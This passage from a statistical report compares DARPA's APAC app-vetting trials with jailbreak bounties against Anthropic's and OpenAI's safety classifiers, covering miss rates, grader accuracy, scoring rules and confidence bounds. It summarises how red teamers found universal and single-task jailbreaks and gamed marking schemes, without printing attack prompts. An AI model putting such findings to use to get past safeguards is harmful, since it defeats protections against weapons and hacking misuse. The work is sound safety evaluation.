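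|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production-grade system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took them 30 hours. That is 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, the lowest rate of the four systems. The paper presents this as the strongest result of the series.

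The production-grade system may well be better, but one high-risk vulnerability instead of two or three is too small a difference to support that ranking with much confidence. If attempts against it succeeded independently at the two-stage system's rate, attackers would find an average of 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the rate for separate classifiers, which was more than twice as high, they would find one or none about 12% of the time.

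Anthropic also changed the rules between systems. For the last two, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions with their marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones. These changes should have helped participants find universal jailbreaks, which makes the two results of zero somewhat more impressive, but they also make the rates harder to compare.

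The number of attempts also depends on which users Anthropic counted. It left out users whose requests the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, to exclude people who were using their free access for something else. This rule could also remove attempts by someone who had found a reliable way past the classifiers.

Participants in the bounty made 569,000 attempts and found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system. According to a footnote in the paper, however, expert red teamers working outside the bounty did find one, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's result therefore didn't show that none existed. Testers also found no universal jailbreak for the production-grade system, but they made only about a third as many attempts.

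False alarms fell as well, though the size of the drop depends on the comparison. Anthropic measured a 0.05% refusal rate for the production-grade system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It described this as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, using the 0.38 percentage points from early 2025. Measured against the separate classifiers' 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. The two systems in between refused slightly less than the production-grade one.

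### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. The main worry was now hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, which are modelled on the earlier classifiers. A probe screens all traffic, and a trained classifier examines whatever the probe flags. If a request is blocked, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles it on most of Anthropic's products.

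In the hacking trials, attackers had to get the model to carry out tasks, some of which involved long sequences of actions, instead of just answering questions. Anthropic chose tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so that a failed attack would point to the safeguards and not to a lack of ability. It expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, though not to be perfect.

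Several groups tested them, with different results:

- **Public bounty:** The security company Gray Swan ran a competition that received about 100,000 attempts, representing roughly 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak and two jailbreaks for single tasks, both among the simpler ones.
- **Private bounty:** Vetted participants made 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 itself, and none succeeded.
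- **Automated attacker:** An AI agent built by Anthropic completed 5% of a set of short tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7 with their ordinary safeguards.
- **Trajectory Labs:** This outside tester found one strategy that succeeded on a demanding task, and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version of the safeguards. It also succeeded on several simpler tasks but found no universal jailbreak.
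- **10a Labs and ALICE:** 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on one task without success. ALICE could not get the model to complete any of its tasks.

Participants in the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. They had no direct programming access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic listed all three limits as reasons for caution. Its own automated attacker could go back after a block, and it succeeded on a larger share of its tasks than the participants did of their attempts. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a task allowed hundreds of turns and was therefore a much bigger unit than one attempt.

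The results differed most clearly between two groups that tested the same launch version. An unnamed partner sent harmful single requests about hacking, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The model complied with none of them, so anyone judging by this test alone would have put the failure rate at zero. Red teamers at the AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak in a few hours that got answers to single requests of this general kind. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but could not yet get it to complete long tasks reliably. The institute warned that these results were interim and that the time its red teamers took did not measure how strong the safeguards were compared with others.

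The June counts describe safeguards that Anthropic altered within weeks, which shows how quickly a trial result can go out of date. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon had identified a cybersecurity risk, and Anthropic added safeguards to address it before access resumed on 1 July. It later changed the biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) had announced newer versions of both models.

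Anthropic stated that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in the intermediate version, Fable 5.1. "Critical" is the highest of five levels on a draft scale that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, so the statement does not rule out less serious jailbreaks. Outsiders may also disagree with the company about whether a jailbreak occurred at all. Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic had rejected a researcher's examples from Fable 5, concluding that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general, publicly available information.

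Fable 5's safeguards intervened far more often than the weapons classifiers had. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports interventions in under 5% of sessions on average. Many of these were intentional, since much of security professionals' work looks like an attack. Anthropic also set a wide safety margin, knowing that it would block some harmless requests. The 5% is therefore not a false-alarm rate. It is also a share of sessions, whereas the earlier 0.05% was a share of queries.

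### Trials of OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI has also run bounties. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes one for GPT-5.5, limited to the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Participants had from 28 April to 27 July 2026 to find a single prompt that would get answers to all five biology questions from a fresh chat without setting off moderation. The first to succeed would receive $25,000, with smaller awards for partial success. Anthropic had accepted strategies that needed small adjustments between questions, so zero successes would be weaker evidence of robustness under OpenAI's stricter rule.

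OpenAI has also given the AI Security Institute much more information than bounty participants usually get. For tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The institute could read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off some safeguards so the testers could examine others separately. This arrangement is the closest equivalent to APAC, whose red teams could run the detection tools on their own drafts.

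For its next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI greatly increased its automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. Human experts and outside testers also looked for gaps.

Despite this effort, the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card. The large automated search had evidently missed attacks that a small team of experts could find. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks, and the jailbroken model apparently performed as well as usual on public hacking tests. OpenAI reproduced and fixed these particular attacks before the release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

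OpenAI reports that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits the improvement to training the model itself, so the figures measure the model's own refusals, not the miss rates of the classifiers around it. According to the system card, OpenAI also checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new rounds of automated attacks. Checking old jailbreaks is a sensible way to confirm fixes, but a model that passes every check can still be vulnerable to a new attack.

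Few of these trials measured misses and false alarms together. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an outside test that comes closer. It includes harmless, ambiguous and high-risk biology prompts, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. The best models correctly refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. Such tests help compare systems, but they use a prepared set of prompts instead of an attacker who keeps trying.

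### The designs side by side

The following table compares APAC with five trials of AI safeguards.

| Trial | Unit tested | Attackers' knowledge | Feedback | Budget | Success criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APAC, 2012–2015 | One app, judged by a tool and its analysts | Copies of the tools, which they could run | Tool output on draft apps; some results from earlier rounds | Paid professional teams over six engagements | The analysts fail to identify the planted malice |
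| Anthropic's first bounty, 2024 | One strategy on ten questions | Outline of the system | Response to each query; grading, then one resubmission | 183 active people, over 3,000 hours in two months | Ten answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | Eight questions, one per level | Published paper on the method | Automated grading during the challenge | 339 people, about 3,700 hours in one week | All eight levels passed; one strategy throughout for the larger prize |
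| Production-grade classifiers, 2026 paper | One strategy on eight questions | Published research; sample questions and marking schemes | Response to each query; grading of reports | About 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours | More than five answers for a high-risk vulnerability, eight for a universal jailbreak |
| Gray Swan's public bounty, June 2026 | Hacking tasks carried out by the model | Published research on similar classifiers | Visible blocks, with no going back afterwards | About 100,000 attempts in roughly 1,000 hours | The model completes a task and does the key work itself |
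| AI Security Institute on OpenAI's biology safeguards | One strategy across biology questions | Prototypes, internal policy and monitors' reasoning | Monitors' reasoning; tests with some safeguards off | A team of red-teaming and biosecurity experts | A universal jailbreak |

APAC and the Anthropic bounties differ most in what counts as a failure. In APAC, every malicious app that got past the analysts was a miss. An Anthropic bounty mainly measures whether one strategy worked on a whole list of questions. To meet a similar standard, an APAC red team would have needed one way of hiding malicious code that worked in eight or ten different apps. By APAC's standard, the 2024 bounty produced dozens of misses, since more than 30 reports got an answer to the easiest question alone.

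The number of tries differs almost as much. An APAC red team had one chance to get each finished app past the analysts, while participants in the 2026 trials made roughly 100 attempts an hour against the complete system. The 198,000 attempts in the AI trials far outnumber MIT's 41 malicious apps, but many of the attempts must have been small variations on one another, so they amount to fewer than 198,000 separate tests.

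AI developers have a clear advantage over APAC in measuring false alarms. Anthropic could run its classifiers on a month of real traffic and count the refusals, whereas APAC's later trials included no harmless apps.

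## Deciding what counts as a miss

Suppose an analyst rejects a malicious app because of an ordinary security bug, without ever finding the malicious code the red team hid. The app stays out of the store, but whether this counts as a miss depends on the scoring rule, and APAC's organisers changed theirs partway through the programme. AI developers similarly have to decide whether a chatbot's vague or partial answer to a dangerous question counts as a miss. An upper bound on the failure rate calculated from a count of misses covers only the failures that the scoring rule counts.

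### The APAC Oracle

In the earliest experiments, Five Directions gave a team credit for any problem that could reasonably pass for malware. The teams could not tell whether they had found the planted malice or an accidental flaw, so they tended to stop at the first suspicious thing. By Experiment 2A the apps contained many accidental flaws, from simple bugs to real security holes, and analysts who stopped at one of these never found the malice that the red teams had hidden more carefully.

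The Oracle, introduced in Experiment 2B, was meant to keep them searching. It worked like this:

1. A team that found something suspicious emailed a description to Five Directions during the trial.
2. If the description matched the planted malice, the Oracle replied that the team could stop analysing the app.
3. If it did not match, the Oracle replied "Keep looking", and the team went on until it found the planted malice, gave up or ran out of time.

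These two replies caused a problem for teams that had found the right part of an app but described it too vaguely, because "Keep looking" could send them away from the code they needed to examine. After Engagement 3 there were three possible replies: the report was detailed enough and described the planted malice, it was detailed enough but described something else, or it needed more detail before the Oracle would evaluate it. Five Directions asked for more detail whether or not a team was on the right track, so the request didn't reveal whether the team had found the malice.

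The teams sent more than 100 queries in 3A and spent much longer on each app than in 2A. Five Directions attributed the extra time to the Oracle and thought the new results showed more accurately what the tools could detect.

A real app store has no Oracle, because nobody there knows whether a developer has hidden something malicious or what it is. From 2B onwards, APAC measured how often teams could find malice when someone who already knew about it corrected their wrong guesses. Without those corrections, teams would presumably have stopped too early on some apps and missed more.

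The emails from 5A give a rough idea of how much this mattered. Five teams analysed 12 apps each, and 7 of the 60 analyses failed. Only about thirty emails concerned anything other than a correct detection, and some of those were follow-up details or questions about compiling, so the teams were not relying on the Oracle for most apps. But if ten of the analyses that eventually succeeded had instead ended at a wrong guess, there would have been 17 misses instead of 7.

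In one respect the Oracle made the trials harder than real vetting. A store that rejects a malicious app for the wrong reason still keeps the malware out, at least until the developer fixes the bug and resubmits. Once the Oracle was in place, APAC gave no credit for such rejections. Counting them as misses would raise Iowa State's miss rate from 8% to 18% if all six apps in which it found only unintended problems contained planted malice.

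### Harmless apps that became malicious

After 3A, Five Directions listed every unintended problem that the teams had reported and asked DARPA which ones were serious enough to affect the scores. As a result, the scoring changed for three of the ten apps:

- **Meetloaf:** The red team had built this app to be harmless. Teams now got credit only if they had reported that other apps on the phone could feed it malicious web input.
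- **Vermilion:** This app was also meant to be harmless. Teams now got credit for reporting that it sent images over the network unencrypted, saved them to the external memory card, or leaked information to the system log.
- **PasswordVault:** This app was malicious from the start. Teams now also got credit for noticing that it copied passwords to the clipboard.

A team that had called Meetloaf or Vermilion harmless, the right answer when the trial began, now got no credit for it. The trial had only ten apps, so each was worth 10 percentage points. Stanford, UCSB and the control team each gained 10 points, while Iowa State and Washington each lost 10.

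Five Directions did not consider the changes significant, which is reasonable when comparing teams, since MIT and Utah stayed in the lead. They matter more when calculating a failure rate. The experiment began with eight malicious apps and effectively ended with ten, so a single miss fell from 12.5% to 10% of the malicious apps. A report of Meetloaf's weakness, originally counted as a false alarm, now counted as a correct detection. With no harmless apps left, the experiment could no longer measure false alarms.

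The same review after 3B led to no changes, and an updated version of Vermilion kept its harmless label.

### Knowing that there is something to find

The updated Vermilion was the easiest app in 3B, and six of the seven teams classified it correctly. Five Directions thought the Oracle had helped, because a team could safely conclude that the app was harmless if the Oracle rejected all of the team's suspicions. Analysts at a real app store have no such signal and must decide for themselves when to stop looking.

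In 4A the teams knew that every app was malicious. They could not score by guessing, because they had to describe the malice, but this knowledge kept Utah searching one app for 152 hours and another for 114. Utah missed only one app in 4A, so it must have found the malice in at least one of these two. If it had given up on both, it would have missed two or three apps, and its miss rate would have been 14% or 21% instead of 7%.

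An analyst at a real store would have good reason to give up. Suppose that one app in 1,000 is malicious, and that 20 hours of work exposes 90% of malicious apps. If 20 hours of work finds nothing, the chance that the app is malicious has fallen to about 1 in 10,000. In 4A, where every app was malicious, the chance was still 100%. The miss rates from all-malicious trials therefore reflect persistence that would make little sense in a store.

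### How much detail makes an answer harmful

To decide whether a chatbot's answer in Anthropic's 2024 bounty was harmful enough to count, Sharma and colleagues had a model without safeguards answer each question five times. A language model listed the key information in each answer, and they combined the lists into a marking scheme. Another model then counted how many of the scheme's topics a red teamer's answer covered. On one question, the answers from the model without safeguards covered an average of 9.2 of the 12 topics, so a red teamer's answer had to cover at least 5 to reach the half-detail threshold.

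Anthropic paid bounty participants for an answer once it reached half detail, so they had little reason to aim higher. The full-detail results look more reassuring than the half-detail ones, but they measure how often participants reached full detail while aiming for half. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

If the grading is accurate, an upper bound on half-detail answers also holds for full-detail answers, because every full-detail answer has at least half the detail, but the reverse is not necessarily true. A developer who wants a cautious bound should therefore use the lower threshold. Kaur makes the related point that flagging borderline answers as well raises the measured rate of harm, which can make a rare kind of failure measurable with a test of practical size.

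The lower threshold can also count answers as misses when they are not really harmful. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the marking scheme, either by rewording questions until they seemed harmless or by getting very long answers that covered many topics. One answer scored 8 out of 12 without mentioning the poison the question was about. Sharma and colleagues read such answers and judged many of them much less useful than an unguarded model's.

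The bounty's count of passing answers may therefore be too high. However, the developer made this judgement after the results were in, and Sharma and colleagues accept that the marking scheme could produce errors in both directions. For their later automated test, they had another model check whether each answer addressed the original question. This check, which the bounty lacked, reduced the number of harmless answers that the graders marked as harmful.

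Feedback also worked differently in the two programmes. APAC's Oracle helped the defenders, which would tend to reduce misses, while Anthropic told attackers which of their answers had passed, which would tend to increase them. Sharma and colleagues point out that a real user without expertise would struggle to judge whether an answer was any good.

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, objected to the bounty's focus on universal jailbreaks because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend their criterion with a simple model. The best participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a dangerous process. The chance of getting detailed answers for every step of a ten-step process would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about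 0.6%.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, which Sharma and colleagues present as a simplification. It is most persuasive when someone needs the chatbot's help at every step. If they can find nine of the answers elsewhere, they need only one from the chatbot, and Willison's objection seems right.

### Who grades the answers

Human experts cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers, so developers and researchers usually rely on AI graders. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four of these graders with human judgements on the same 596 answers. Three people labelled each answer, and their majority verdict was treated as correct. One grader was a classifier trained for this task, and the other three were small general-purpose language models given short instructions.

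The table gives the share of harmful answers that each grader recognised and the attack success rate it would have reported. The success rates follow from Gao's accuracy figures.

| Grader | Harmful answers recognised | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority | (reference) | 45% |
| Trained classifier | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 3% |

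The reported success rate for the same answers ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the grader. Gao did not tune the instructions for the general-purpose models, and larger models would probably do much better. But a low success rate from an untested grader is weak evidence that the defence works. If a trial used the weakest of these graders, which recognises only about one harmful answer in 17, and put an upper bound of 1% on the success rate, the true rate could be as high as 17%.

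Graders can also make a defence look worse than it is. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers that four AI models gave under various attacks. On average, the automated graders they tested did only slightly better than chance. But people labelled only answers that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the obvious refusals and made the task much harder, so the result does not mean that AI graders are useless on ordinary answers.

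The human labels depended on a threshold too. Labellers rated answers on a five-point scale and counted level three ("partial compliance") and above as harmful. They judged whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. Anthropic's marking schemes were instead based on specific technical content, so the two methods could easily give different results when a model tried to comply but gave a useless answer.

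Schwinn and colleagues also found that graders' mistakes make attacks that generate many answers look more successful. One method they tested made up to 10,000 attempts per question. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, then 10,000 harmless answers will produce about ten apparent successes.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (which they call "conceptual coherence") and measure those quantities accurately ("measurement validity"). They liken a failure of conceptual coherence to a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

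Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaking methods, giving each method about 50 attempts at every question but trying the baseline, the plain questions with no jailbreak, only once. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain questions 50 attempts each on one of the same models, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of them. The best jailbreaking method had scored 88%. The graders were not identical, so the five-point gap is only approximate, but much of the jailbreaks' advantage seems to have come from the extra attempts.

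Some of the questions in that comparison were not harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten questions meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities and judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Answering an acceptable question is not a failure, so counting it as a miss inflates the failure rate.

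Even with identical rules and good questions, grading errors can make two equally safe systems look different. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of harmful answers that the grader recognises, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. On average, the reported success rate will be

*ta* + *f*(1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks on each of two systems succeed and the grader is 80% accurate on both, yet the reported success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the grader marks 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes on the first system, but 76% and 16% on the second. Checking the grader's overall accuracy would not reveal that the grader caused the gap.

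The formula matters most when failures are rare. If the true success rate is 0.1%, and the grader recognises 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the reported rate will be about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten reported successes will be grading errors. People can check a few reported successes by hand, but to find the harmful answers the grader missed, they would have to search through all the others.

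### Misses and false alarms

A bound on a detector's miss rate is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Lowering a classifier's threshold for blocking reduces misses and increases false alarms, so a developer can reach almost any miss rate by refusing enough harmless requests, and can reach zero by blocking everything.

Anthropic's 2024 prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic and cut the success rate of the sampled red-team prompts from 14% to 0.5%. Blocking 44% of requests at random would have cut it only to about 8%, so the classifiers were clearly distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. However, the 0.5% rate applies only to a system that refuses that much ordinary traffic.

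For the improved classifiers, Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms. They tried different combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers, ruled out those that refused too many harmless requests, and kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks. On a public collection of longer conversations, for example, the limit was an increase of half a percentage point in the refusal rate. With a higher limit, the same classifiers could have caught more jailbreaks.

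The improved classifiers added few refusals across all traffic, but Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry, so a chemistry student would run into false alarms more often than the overall figure suggests.

In APAC, a tool's false alarms took up analysts' time. Ernst and colleagues found that an auditor who did not know the app needed about 30 minutes per 1,000 lines of code to review the warnings from Washington's tool and the developer's list of permitted flows. The red-team apps averaged 8,000 lines, so four apps of average size would take about 16 hours, slightly more than the 15 person-hours each team had for four apps in 3B. A team that runs out of time checking false alarms can miss malware that its tool has already flagged.

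## From a count of misses to an upper bound

In Experiment 4A, MIT's team examined 14 malicious apps and missed none. A team with a true miss rate of 5% would have had about an even chance of missing none, and a team with a true miss rate of 10% would have had a 23% chance. The result therefore makes very high miss rates implausible, but it doesn't show that MIT's rate was zero or even low. Standard statistical methods can use the result to calculate an upper bound on that rate.

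### The bound for a clean record

Suppose that a detector misses a share *p* of the items in some population, and that a tester draws *n* items from it independently. The chance that the detector misses none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the miss rate, the smaller this chance, so there is one value of *p* at which it is exactly 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

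For *n* = 14, the upper bound is 19%. If MIT's true miss rate were higher than that, the chance of no misses would have been less than 5%.

Statisticians call this a 95% upper confidence bound. The 95% means that someone who always calculated bounds this way would set them too low at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that MIT's own miss rate is under 19%, because that probability would also depend on what we believed about MIT before the trial.

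The bound is roughly 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this "rule of three" familiar to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it for series of more than 30 patients to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. With 14 apps the rule gives 21% instead of the exact 19%, and with 41 apps the two formulas almost agree.

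Statistical software may report a higher upper bound for the same data. The usual 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, but when the count is zero, there can be no error at the lower end because the true rate can't be below zero. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that the interval then gives 97.5% confidence. For MIT's 14 apps, its upper end is 23%. The bounds below use 95% confidence on the upper side only.

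The usual "plus or minus" margin of error doesn't work here because it is calculated from the observed rate. When that rate is zero, the margin is also zero, even with only 14 apps. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warned AI evaluators against this kind of interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, because it usually makes the results look much more certain than they are.

### The bound when there are some misses

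The Clopper-Pearson bound extends the same reasoning to any number of misses. If a detector misses *k* items out of *n*, the bound is the miss rate *U* at which the chance of *k* or fewer misses would be exactly 5%:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *U*ⁱ (1 − *U*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over *i* from 0 to *k*.

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* items the detector misses. With *k* = 0, only the term (1 − *U*)ⁿ remains, which gives the formula for a clean record. For large *n*, the bound is about 4.7/*n* after one miss and 6.3/*n* after two.

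Both formulas assume that the trials are independent, that every trial has the same chance of a miss, and that the items come from one fixed population. The second assumption still allows apps to vary widely in difficulty if the tester draws them at random, since each draw then has the same chance of producing a hard one. The bound applies to the average miss rate over the population.

The bound for a trial with no misses is valid for the average chance of missing the apps in that trial, even if they were not drawn at random, provided the misses are independent. APAC's apps were not a random sample, so applying the bound to other apps requires an argument about how the red teams made the ones in the trial.

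### Bounds from the APAC counts

The table applies these formulas to the counts that APAC's participants published. The bounds are new calculations and treat every trial as independent.

| Count | Misses | Trials | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, Experiment 4A | 0 | 14 apps | 0% | 19% |
| MIT, Experiments 4A to 6B | 0 | 41 apps | 0% | 7.0% |
| Iowa State, first phase | 5 | 62 apps | 8.1% | 16% |
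| Iowa State, if six more apps count as misses | 11 | 62 apps | 18% | 28% |
| Washington's tool, information-flow malware | 2 | 47 apps | 4.3% | 13% |
| Washington's tool, all malware | 12 | 57 apps | 21% | 32% |
| MIT's DroidSafe, individual leaks | 0 | 69 leaks | 0% | 4.2% |
| MIT's DroidSafe, apps containing those leaks | 0 | 24 apps | 0% | 11.7% |

For Iowa State, the scoring rule affects the upper bound more than the allowance for chance does. In the six extra apps, Holland and colleagues found only unintended malicious behaviour. Counting these apps as misses, which assumes that all six also contained planted malicious behaviour, adds 12 percentage points to the bound, while the allowance for chance adds 8 to 10.

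Washington's 13% bound applies to the tool after the team had extended it in response to the red teams' apps. One extension lets a policy name the exact destination of the data, such as a particular web address, instead of the internet in general. Ernst and colleagues list 11 apps whose malice can be detected only at this level of detail, and the finished tool detected nine of them. If a version without the extension had missed all 11, its bound would be about 36%. The bound for the trials as they happened is probably lower, since some of the 11 may have arrived after the extension was ready. But 13% is too low for a new kind of leak that the team has not seen.

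An upper bound is also a poor estimate of the miss rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious 95% bound can backfire when used in further predictions or decisions, and recommends expressing all the available information as a probability distribution instead. If we start by assuming that every miss rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, MIT's 41 trials without a miss imply a 1 in 43 chance, or 2.3%, of missing the next malicious app. A store expecting 100 similar apps a year would plan for two or three misses using this estimate, but seven using the upper bound.

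*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds makes the exaggeration worse. Suppose a detector misses none of 100 malicious apps, 20 from each of five categories. The bound for all 100 together is 3.0%. The bound for each category is 14%, so the average of the five bounds is also 14%, even though all five categories are very unlikely to be as bad as their bounds allow.

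### What counts as one trial

DroidSafe missed none of the 69 leaks in the 24 apps, so the upper bound on its miss rate is 4.2% if each leak counts as a trial and 11.7% if each app does. The leaks were unevenly spread across the apps. According to MIT, Quickdroid contained 19 of them and SMSBackup contained 10. Half of the apps contained only one leak each.

The formula assumes independent trials, but leaks in the same app are probably not independent, because they may share code and a method of concealment. The older tool that MIT used for comparison missed all 19 leaks in Quickdroid and all 10 in SMSBackup, and the six leaks it found were in four apps. This is weak evidence that misses cluster by app, because a tool that misses 91% of leaks will often miss every leak in an app by chance. Still, there is no good reason to count Quickdroid's 19 leaks as 19 independent trials.

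The miss rate also depends on whether we count leaks or apps. A detector that failed only on Quickdroid would miss 28% of the leaks but 4% of the apps. An app store accepts or rejects whole apps, so the per-app bound of 11.7% is more relevant to it.

Even the apps may not be independent. Three organisations planted the leaks in these 24 apps, and MIT lists several features that made the leaks hard to trace, two of which each appear in 17 apps. If a detector always caught or missed all of an organisation's apps together, there would be only three trials and the bound would be 63%. That is surely too extreme. In Experiment 6A, for instance, Stanford caught six of the eight apps and missed two, although one company may well have written all eight. The effective number of trials is presumably between three and 24, but nobody can calculate it from a record with no misses, because such a record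 doesn't show whether misses cluster.

The red teams also reused some apps. One called Vermilion appeared in Experiments 3A, 3B and 4A, with changes each time. An analyst who had spent hours on one version would already know much of the code in the next, so the later version was an easier test than a completely new app.

The choice of units is even wider in AI trials. Anthropic's 2024 bounty produced no universal jailbreak in 113 reports, which gives a bound of 2.6% per report. Anthropic also counted 183 active participants, which gives 1.6% per participant. Counting individual queries would give a far smaller bound, but on an event that could not happen, because no single query could have answered all ten questions.

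The private bounty on Claude Fable 5 had no successes in 2,000 submissions, which gives an upper bound of 0.15%. If 20 people made all the submissions, and each person's attempts tended to succeed or fail together, it would be safer to count 20 trials, which would raise the bound to 14%. If a developer publishes only the number of submissions, readers can't tell which bound is closer to the truth.

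### Changing tools and choosing the best record

MIT's 41 apps came from five experiments over 13 months, and the team was developing its tool throughout. From Engagement 3 onwards, Five Directions left more time between experiments, partly so that teams could adapt their tools to what they had learned. The 7.0% bound treats the successive versions of MIT's tool as one detector.

This does no harm if the detector never got worse. The early versions would have been at least as likely as the final one to miss an app, so a clean record for all of them is, if anything, stronger evidence about the final version. But the apps changed too, and the final version might have been better at the old apps and worse at the new ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can also introduce a new fault, with no limit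 on the harm it might do. They argue that the only way to regain confidence after a repair seems to be to run the software for a long time without a failure. For someone unwilling to assume steady improvement, the relevant evidence is the 12 apps in Engagement 6, and the bound is 22%.

The bound also depends on where the count starts. MIT missed one app in 3A and another in 3B, just before the 41 clean results began. Anyone who looks back over a record and starts counting after the last miss will find a clean run, however good or bad the detector is. Starting at 4A can still be defended, because after Engagement 3 the trials moved to a newer version of Android and the teams had a long break in which to improve their tools. If we include 3A and 3B, and count all ten apps in 3A as malicious after the change in scoring, MIT missed 2 of 54 malicious apps and the bound is 11%.

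MIT also attracts attention because it did best, so a bound calculated for it as if no other team had competed is too low. Suppose all five teams that took part from 4A to 6B had the same true miss rate of 7%. Each would have about a 5% chance of no misses over 41 apps, but if their misses were independent, the chance that at least one team had no misses would be 23%.

A simple correction is to calculate a 99% bound for each team. Each bound then has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the five is wrong is at most 5%, and we can safely pick any team. MIT's bound for the 41 apps rises from 7.0% to 10.6%. The 99% bound from only the 12 apps in Engagement 6 is 32%.

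The 32% calculation shows how much of the 7.0% depends on assumptions about the tool, the apps and the competition, which we can't check from the count of 41. I don't think the 32% is a better estimate of how good MIT's detector was, because MIT's record was excellent and much of the increase comes from leaving out most of that record.

### How many trials a low bound needs

Rearranging the formula gives the number of trials needed for a particular bound. A detector has to catch 299 malicious items in a row for a bound of 1%, and 2,995 for a bound of 0.1%. If it misses one, the number of trials needed for the 1% bound rises to 473.

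APAC was far too small for this. The red team delivered 12 apps for Engagement 6, when engagements were about six months apart. At that rate, collecting 299 apps would have taken more than 12 years. Most apps in 4A took five to fifteen hours to analyse, so each research team would also have needed roughly 1,500 to 4,500 hours to analyse all 299.

The detector's true miss rate must also be well below the bound that the developer hopes to establish if the test is to have a good chance of succeeding. A detector with a true miss rate of just under 1% has only about a 5% chance of getting through 299 items without a miss. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%, so even a detector that comfortably meets the 1% target would fail to establish that bound about 26% of the time.

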